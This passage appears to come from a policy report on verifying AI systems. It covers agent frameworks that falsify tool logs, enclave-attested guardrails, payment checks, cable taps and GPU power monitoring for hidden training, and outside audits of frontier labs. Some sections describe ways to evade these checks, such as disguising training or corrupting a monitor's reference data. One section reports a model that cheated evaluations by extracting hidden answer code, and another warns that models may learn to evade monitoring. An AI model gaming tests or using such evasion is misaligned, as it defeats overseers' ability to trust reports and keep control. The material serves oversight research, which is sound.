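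Researchers are working on both difficulties. One approach derives a chip's key from tiny random variations in its silicon, so the vendor never has to install a key or keep a copy. Researchers are also trying to examine finished chips without destroying them. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year program for the key circuit alone and thinks a complete open enclave is years away.

Whether hardware is the largest gap depends on who is checking. For a domestic regulator that trusts Intel or Nvidia more than it trusts M's developer, it matters more who holds the machines and whether there are mistakes like those found at WhatsApp. Between rival governments, hardware is probably the largest gap, as Gloria Z argues. Commercial demand has funded most of the progress on enclaves so far, but Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by making its product withstand a hostile state, so governments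 that want such chips may have to pay for them.

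## Oversight when the agent framework is not trusted

An overseer could have proof that M's committed weights produced every answer and still not know what M did as an agent. M only writes text, including requests to use tools. The agent framework carries out those requests, passes the results back, writes most of the prompts, applies the safeguards and keeps the log. A framework that is faulty or designed to deceive can misreport all of this.

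Suppose a user asks an agent running on M to buy a printer for at most $300. A dishonest framework could skip the spending check, order a $900 laptop to another address, and log it as a $280 printer. It could also send M a false confirmation that the printer was on its way, which M would pass on to the user.

Records can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in SWE-agent, a widely used programming framework that accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single request, and saved a record that mentioned neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, 19 of 28 records lacked tool requests the model had made. An honest developer can also install a malicious component. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) mentions an email tool whose publisher released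 15 clean versions before adding code that stole messages.

### What a tamper-evident log shows

A common remedy is a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. But whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. They can also delete the latest entries, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, a second party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the regulator received both every evening, someone could still change that day's purchases unnoticed before the evening, but not afterwards.

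Even a log that nobody can rewrite may be false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another programming framework, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, states that it does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the log.

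Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading the log can rule out actions the framework didn't record. Two versions of the same month could produce identical logs. In one, the agent made two purchases, and the user approved both. In the other, it also made a third purchase without approval, and the framework didn't record it. Any rule that reads only the log must give the same result for both, so a rule that is never wrong has to return "undecidable" for the claim that the user approved every purchase. Signatures don't help, because the framework signs the same entries in both cases.

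The proof also shows that such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One unapproved purchase refutes it, if the record of approvals is complete. Confirming it requires independent records that would have revealed any exception. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems in certain uses to log events automatically, but Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

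Careful readers catch some false records, but not reliably. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, and panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

### A second record outside the framework

None of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Their remedy is a separate ledger, written by software the framework can't control. A proxy records all traffic between the framework and the model, and the ledger also lists every program started and every file changed. A simple comparison of the ledger with the framework's own record then finds events that the framework left out and events it recorded that never happened.

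In a test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. On the unaltered records, it flagged only tool requests that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

Oversight is harder when the framework gives the model the same false information it puts in its record. Dai and colleagues built a framework that changed failing software test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The recorded traffic contained the same false results. But the ledger also held each test program's exit code, which exposed the changes in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the printer, the equivalent evidence would have to come from the shop or the bank.

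The ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and every copy matched exactly. A business that rents M could use the same check on a framework from another company. The check would be much less useful to a regulator that doubts M's developer, because the developer would hold the provider's copies and might also run the ledger. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes putting the recorders in secure enclaves and numbering their entries, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This works only for actions that pass through a recorder.

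### Proving that a guardrail ran

Enclaves can also protect the safeguards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026) describes how a developer can prove, without revealing how the agent works, that a particular guardrail (a filter on what the agent reads and does) processed an answer.

A public program containing the guardrail starts inside an Amazon enclave, which measures it. The developer then loads its private agent into the enclave, where the agent can reach its language model only through a proxy that applies the guardrail to every input, tool request and output. The enclave's attestation covers the public program and a hash of the answer.

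The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a chatbot on Telegram. Writing answers and applying the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the ordinary server's $0.0104, mainly because everything has to fit in memory. That is still only about $140 a month. The researchers also tampered with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer in 210 attempts, and verification caught them all.

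The researchers warn users not to treat the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests. The guardrail also has to be public, so a malicious developer can test harmful answers on a copy until some pass. A financial news agent could mislead its users this way and still show them valid proofs. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the public program to run commands that bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not their own code.

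The demonstration had two further gaps that would matter to a regulator. The enclave called Llama Guard through a commercial service instead of running it internally, so users have to trust that service to run the right model. The chatbot's attestation covered the answer but not the question, so a developer could present a genuine "yes, that is safe" as the reply to a different question. The full design can include the question in the attestation.

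In the printer example, an attestation could show that a purchase request went through a named spending check. But, like M's attested answers, the attestation protects only people who verify it, because the developer could give the same card to a second copy of the agent outside the enclave.

### Signing each exchange with the model

Requests to a model often pass through several companies' software, and any of these companies may alter the request or the answer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding to each response a signature that ties a hash of the request to a hash of the answer. If an intermediary has a legitimate reason to change the request, such as adding a company policy, it signs a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the user's request to the one the model processed. Similar receipts cover changes to the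 answer. When an answer arrives in pieces, a hash chain shows whether any are out of order or missing, including at the end.

The user chooses which parts of the request to sign and can also sign that a field was empty, which prevents an intermediary from filling it in undetected.

If M's developer signs the responses, the signatures also cover M's tool requests. If the framework orders a laptop, it can show a signed response in which M asked for one only if M did ask. But the framework passes on the shop's reply in the next request it sends to M, so the signature on that exchange shows only what the framework told M. The framework can also leave a whole exchange out of its log.

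Guan lists several things that AEX does not prove:

- that the answer is true
- that particular weights produced it
- that there were no hidden prompts or searches
- that an intermediary's changes were reasonable, or that the user can see every intermediate version

If the signer is dishonest, a signature proves only that the signer produced it. AEX can therefore help an honest developer expose a dishonest reseller or framework, but it can't protect a regulator from a dishonest developer. In a prototype that ran on one machine with a simulated model, checking a response took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. These figures are weak evidence of how long checks would take in a commercial service.

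### What enclaves leave open for agents

*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), lists nine security goals for agents. Proof-of-Guardrail mainly serves execution integrity, meaning that the intended code ran. AEX serves two others, showing who sent a message and where its contents came from. It can work with or without an enclave.

According to the survey, enclaves don't show that a tool's reply is true or that a web page contains no planted instructions. Of the seven systems the survey compares in detail, only two directly protect tool requests, and none fully prevents a host from passing off old evidence as new.

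Old evidence is a particular problem for agents because they retain information between tasks. A host may be able to restore an enclave to an earlier saved state. If this also reverted the agent's record of its spending, the agent could spend the same $300 twice.

Agents also hand work to other agents. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining attestations across a chain of agents. Even with such a method, an overseer would know which software ran at each step but not whether the final action was still what the user asked for.

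### Checks at the bank

A more direct approach is for the organization that can carry out or refuse an action to check it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt telling a model to follow the rules can't enforce them, because enforcement needs something independent that can refuse. A bank can enforce its rules this way if it holds the payment credentials and the framework doesn't.

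AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one such arrangement. Google introduced the protocol in 2025 and treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. A purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs its contents and price.
2. A screen with no language model behind it shows the purchase to the user, who approves it with a signature.
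3. The company that holds the card details, such as a bank, checks the approval and releases a credential limited to this purchase.
4. The shop checks that the user approved the basket it signed, takes the payment, and returns a signed receipt. The payment processor issues another.

If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance. The agent then signs the purchase with its own key, and the bank and the shop check the purchase against those limits. Deterministic code must do the checking, so that nobody can talk a language model into approving a payment.

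The $900 laptop would now fail because the user signed a limit of $300, but a $290 printer that doesn't work with the user's computer would pass. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase matches the user's intent, since an attacker can manipulate the catalog or messages the agent relies on before anyone signs. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment was available, so they demonstrated the attacks on their own test system.

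The protocol also has an option that could undo much of its protection against a dishonest framework. The bank and shop may accept a signature from a company on a list of trusted agent providers instead of one made with the user's own key. If the framework's maker is on the list, it could approve purchases in the user's name. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all roles. A regulator should therefore ask who holds the approval key and who controls the screen.

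Banks could also check where an amount came from. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), an agent must transfer an amount equal to a quarter of the user's balance at a second bank. The second bank signs a statement that the balance is $1,200, and the bank making the transfer accepts $300 because it can check the division. Any other amount would need the user's explicit consent.

### Other outside checks

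Many services have no rules for agents, but an employer can put its own gateway in front of those services. Kodathala built one that runs on a separate machine, holds the passwords and decides whether to allow each tool request. It requires a recent signed message from the user and applies rules that the agent can't read or change. In a set of simulated banking tasks, it blocked all seven requests that served an attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

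The gateway has to be the agent's only way to act. When Kodathala left two frameworks' built-in tools switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. A dishonest framework could also wait for a genuine message from the user and then request something different. The gateway would block that request only if it broke the rules.

Employers can compare records too. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail server shows that the email was sent. But the firm's authorization server, which records approvals, has no approval for that email. If that server's records are complete, this email refutes the claim. In a variation, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log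 shows only three. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so these records don't establish whether the agent sent it.

Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that every service an agent contacts sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt. The main obstacle may be commercial, since services currently have no reason to take part.

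### One purchase, three places to check it

The table shows which statements about the purchase an overseer could still rely on if the framework were dishonest but the enclave and the bank worked as intended.

| Statement | Check inside the framework | Check in an enclave | Check at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase cost no more than $300 | No | Only if the enclave verifies the shop's signed price | Yes |
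| The user approved it | No | Only if the enclave checks the user's own signature | Yes, if the user's own key signed it |
| A named guardrail checked it | No | Yes, if it has an attestation | No |
| M asked for it | No | Only if the enclave also handles the traffic with M | No |
| The card was charged | No | No, only that the agent sent the order | Yes |
| The record lists every purchase | No | Only if the agent has no other way to pay and the host can't restore an old state | Yes, for this card |
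| It was what the user wanted | No | No | No |

A check inside the framework is still useful when the framework is honest and M makes a mistake. It is quick and can use the whole conversation, but it offers no protection against a dishonest framework.

With an enclave, the overseer has to trust the chip vendor or cloud company and the people who reviewed the public program. With the bank, the overseer has to trust the bank, which has little reason to protect M's developer and may lose money if it approves a fraudulent payment. The bank therefore seems the best place for the main check on purchases. It could also refuse any payment that arrives without a valid attestation, which would block payments that skipped the guardrail.

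A code repository can serve the same role for software as the bank. It can require a second person to approve M's changes before accepting them, and it keeps its own history of changes. But many of an agent's actions never reach an organization like this. If M gives a user dangerous advice, or the framework deletes files on its own machine, no bank or repository will have a record of it. The overseer then has to rely on an enclave or a separate ledger, and on whoever runs it.

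## Measuring a data center from outside to find undeclared computing

M's developer could supply a valid proof for every answer M gives while training a stronger model in the next building. The proofs would remain valid because they are only about M. Attestations have the same limit. To find a second model, the regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't produce, such as measurements of the traffic on a data center's cables or the current in its power supply.

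Measurements at a data center can expose hidden work only on chips the developer has declared, so somebody also has to look for chips it has not declared.

### Finding the chips

The *Summary* (2026) of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and so easier to secure. A chip could use its built-in key to report its location, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and fake the report.

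Every modern processor leaves the factory with a unique identifier. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, suggests that the chipmaker TSMC publish a commitment to its list of identifiers now, without revealing them. This would cost almost nothing and would prevent anyone from later dropping chips from the list unnoticed.

Some chips would probably still go uncounted. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that intelligence agencies have counted hidden tanks and warheads with a median error of up to 15%. The paper predicts that chips would be easier to count than missiles, but that it would be hard to know whether China had moved 5% of its computing to secret sites.

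### Tapping the cables

For declared chips, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a monitoring system for an agreement between rival states such as the US and China. This 2026 working draft assumes that the host is conspiring with its own government, and that the verifier is a foreign government that would like to steal the host's secrets. The system builds on a proposal by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, to hash everything that enters or leaves a data center. It would work like this:

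1. The host divides its AI servers into groups, perhaps of a few hundred chips each, that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. An optical splitter on each cable copies the traffic to a tap, a simple device that belongs to the verifier. The tap hashes the traffic in chunks, without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
3. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides store the hashes.
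4. The host keeps the traffic, or a way to regenerate it exactly, and a list of what each run of hashes represents, such as M's reply to a particular prompt.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data center. The host has to supply the matching traffic.
6. At least three computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, run the computation again and look for forbidden work. The host trusts one of these computers, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
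7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides see it. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

If the host can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the new run gives a different output, the host may have misdescribed the work, or something may have broken. If the computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

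The host also has to record the conditions that affect rounding, such as the batch size, so that an honest run can be repeated exactly. Cankaya has since called this version of the design outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs may be able to replace the sealed room sooner than expected, and because ways of capturing evidence that are less invasive than taps look promising.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

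Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding or moving any circuits, which makes the change nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope.

Cankaya therefore has each side use its own devices and watch what the other side's devices send. The verifier's tap sees all of the host's traffic, so the host gets a copy of everything the tap transmits. The host also converts the tap's signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. It can remove messages hidden in the timing by sending the signal on in batches or at random intervals. Another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's device, so the host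 can't alter the hashes on the way out.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment, none of which contain computer logic. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Both sides also depend on guards and sensors to monitor who enters the building, what they touch, whether the cables stay in place, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds.

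Rerunning M requires powerful GPUs, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Each side's small trusted computer therefore gives an untrusted GPU the inputs but withholds the output that the host claims, so a tampered GPU can't fake a match.

The design can deter cheating without making all hidden work impossible. It assumes that both states want to keep any cheating secret, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. But deterrence works only if the verifier can tell cheating from a malfunction. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest check in a million failed for technical reasons, there would be at least one unexplained failure on most days. Treating every failure as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheat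 pass off violations as malfunctions. Cankaya says the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating failures but doesn't specify one, and this seems the least finished part of the design.

### Trade secrets and hidden work inside the servers

The sealed room poses the greatest risk to the host because the verifier's computer works directly on model weights, training data and customers' conversations there. For the main servers, Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could keep hidden signals below kilobits per second, which is much easier than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but sending a ten-page description of how the developer trained M would take about four minutes.

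The room therefore needs much stricter protection, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. It might hold only three racks of servers, so it is more practical to guard closely than a whole data center. The verifier's computer could also leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, because the verifier would notice the missing verdict. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

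The taps capture evidence of hidden work only when its data crosses a monitored cable. For work that stays inside the servers, the verifier can estimate an upper limit by comparing the computing or memory the declared requests needed with what the machines can provide. If the declared work used 95% of their capacity, at most 5% was left for anything else.

The verifier can also test whether memory is full. It has the host load random data into all of the memory, then requests pieces of that data from unpredictable locations and measures how long each response takes. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can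 tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

### Cost of the taps

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) of the monitored hardware's price and to take weeks or months to install. No one has built the full system, but other industries already use much of the technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record its network traffic.

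The cost estimate assumes that the total traffic entering and leaving an AI data center is no more than about 100 times the traffic from prompts and replies, but this total has not been measured. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring inference because the chips in a training run exchange far more data. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster cables inside it.

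### Measuring a GPU's electric current

The current a GPU draws also depends on what it is doing, and a probe clamped around the supply cables can measure it without access to any data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200 and 17 models. Their classifier learned from labeled examples of training, inference and other work. According to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, it identified training with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen. Against one disguise its examples lacked, it caught only 48% to 88% of the training. A second test raised this to at least 98%.

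Kimpson's own method, published in November 2026, needs no examples of training. The verifier records the permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to guess how a host might disguise training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described this approach in 2025, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested it with measurements from outside the chip.

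Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by one H200 GPU. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program divided the recordings into five-second windows, calculated 25 features of each, and learned what permitted windows look like. Kimpson then used separate recordings of permitted activity to set the threshold for flagging a window.

Kimpson found that, on recordings from the development stage, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a stronger test on a separate day, the program monitored the GPU continuously and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted text generation, with a median delay of three seconds, but in 47 cases an alarm was already on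 when the burst began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half hour of text generation, though with so little data the true rate during generation could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large site, since inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour from 10,000 GPUs.

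### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends entirely on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the verifier forgets to include something, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

A host that runs training while the verifier is recording can cause a much worse failure, because the program learns to treat training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the data the program learned from, it flagged none of the windows in a separate full fine-tuning run. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the failure.

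An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one experiment, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but the recordings the program learned from did not. The program scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training, and the monitor missed all 188 bursts.

The verifier can look for such failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. In the experiment with the idle time, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training windows, while the working one flagged all. But some corrupted monitors still recognized ordinary training and missed disguised training, so the verifier has to control what the GPU does during the original recording. The verifier should also record on several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from a single day flagged 29% of permitted text generation on other days.

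### From one GPU to a data center

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. The monitor was also in alarm for almost all of the time that the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but doesn't prove a violation.

The model in these experiments had 168 million parameters, and a commercial model like M could easily have thousands of times as many. M's host would also serve several models to customers whose requests vary in length and number, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of permitted work. Kimpson didn't test how the reference or its cost would grow, whether one probe could monitor several GPUs, or how well the method would work against a host that adjusted its disguise to the detector.

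These results are good evidence that current reveals a lot about what one GPU is doing, but weak evidence that a verifier could monitor a data center this way. Kimpson and colleagues detected hidden training in simulated power data for a whole data center, but real data could be much messier. They also found that power measurements limit hidden computing much more tightly if the verifier can rerun the declared work. The taps and probes would therefore probably be more useful together.

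### Stopping all training, or checking it

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about what these tools should verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the two options. Inference-only verification would check that monitored chips run only permitted models, which would support a global pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations, which is probably harder but would allow some training to continue.

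Lui sees growing interest in putting inference first. The plan *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to temporarily pause improvement of the most capable models. Governments could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing for inference.

The technical case for this order is that inference needs little communication between racks of servers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that text prompts bring about 20 kilobytes a second into each rack, while the fast cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes a second. But the post argues that limiting communication would hardly slow training unless verifiers also met at least one of three stricter conditions:

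- accounting for more than 95% of the computing on the declared servers
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained

When the post first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions, and existing systems for re-running outputs left about 1% of the traffic unexplained. The author also assessed what governments could install securely with a year's notice.

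| Measure | Ready within a year? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Devices that limit the data rate | Yes |
| Re-running a sample of outputs | Probably, but perhaps not accurately enough |
| Accounting for computing or memory | Probably, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version |
| Frequent memory wipes | Perhaps impractical |

The author later became more optimistic, expecting prototypes of some of the stricter measures within months, and thought memory accounting and re-running outputs were the most likely to work.

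Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't call it useless. The warning seems reasonable. A system that can only confirm that all training has stopped would be little help to a government that wanted to limit training without stopping it, perhaps so that safety researchers could keep training models. However, most of the evidence so far is about inference, so starting there also makes sense.

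*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit that depends much more on companies' own records. Each company would log all its computing, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, the share of computing used for making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, the error would be almost a third of the 20% in the example.

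### How ready the tools are

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, July 2025) argued that early investment in verification could widen the range of politically possible agreements. The group working on verification was still small in August 2026, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* expresses confidence that companies will be able to prove, for example, that certain chips are doing only inference. Amodo has a commercial interest in this claim, since it builds verification tools and supplied the GPU for Kimpson's experiments.

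In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centers could reopen.

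## What outside auditors and the law can establish

Until better technical tools are ready, what outsiders know about the most advanced models depends largely on evaluators the developers choose to let in. The best known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how much models can do on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models.

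### What METR took from OpenAI

According to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), OpenAI let METR send requests to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" one, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and answered a questionnaire. METR reached the model through OpenAI's API, so it relied on OpenAI to connect it to the right version.

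METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated too often for this to work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

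METR considered none of these numbers robust, so it had to rely partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on test scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. On that basis, it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

METR also relied on OpenAI for information about Sol's misbehavior inside the company. METR took some comfort from the incidents OpenAI shared, since a company that catches cheating and concealment would probably catch worse misbehavior. This reasoning holds up if OpenAI shared a fair selection. METR adds that a future model might have a cleaner record only because it had learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release can't rule this out.

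OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Other facts that evaluators can't check

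For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Testing a model can't establish whether the company has a more capable one.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed that reasoning for hard tasks. METR based this on experimental evidence, but also on information about the models' architecture and on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator with only the model's outputs would struggle to test such statements.

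Developers also decide who gets access, and when. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* uses the same word for the companies' work with CAISI. In September 2026, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested an early version of a previous Mythos model, and later found a substantial gap in ability between that version and the final one.

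Auditors can evaluate a model without its developer's cooperation if its weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, done with no company involvement, were all of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but not yet feasible. By August 2026, METR had staff working at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like" and names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators.

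METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

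Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers at least know where the gaps are.

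A British House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the missing material and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to trust METR's judgment, and METR had to trust Anthropic's data and staff to give it an accurate picture.

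Even so, the access exposed uncertainty that no reader of Anthropic's public documents could have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

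Some reviews go less deep. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only a company's report can find a bad argument but have little chance of finding a false fact. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR also publishes unfavorable findings. In its review of Anthropic's February report (2026), it concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. But if a company did veto a review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

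### The Llama 4 leaderboard

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one became public in April 2025. Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta had released different weights. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but not prominently. When the leaderboard's operators tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

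Before releasing Llama 4, Meta also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard and published the top scorer, according to research by Singh and others cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if nobody tampers with anything. If all 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level.

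People noticed the mismatch quickly because they could download Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard. With a closed model like M, they could only have run the statistical tests on its answers. A proof or attestation that tied the score to particular weights would have exposed the switch, but not the other 26 attempts.

### A real evaluation inside an enclave

Evaluators also worry that the questions they send to a developer's API will end up in a later model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

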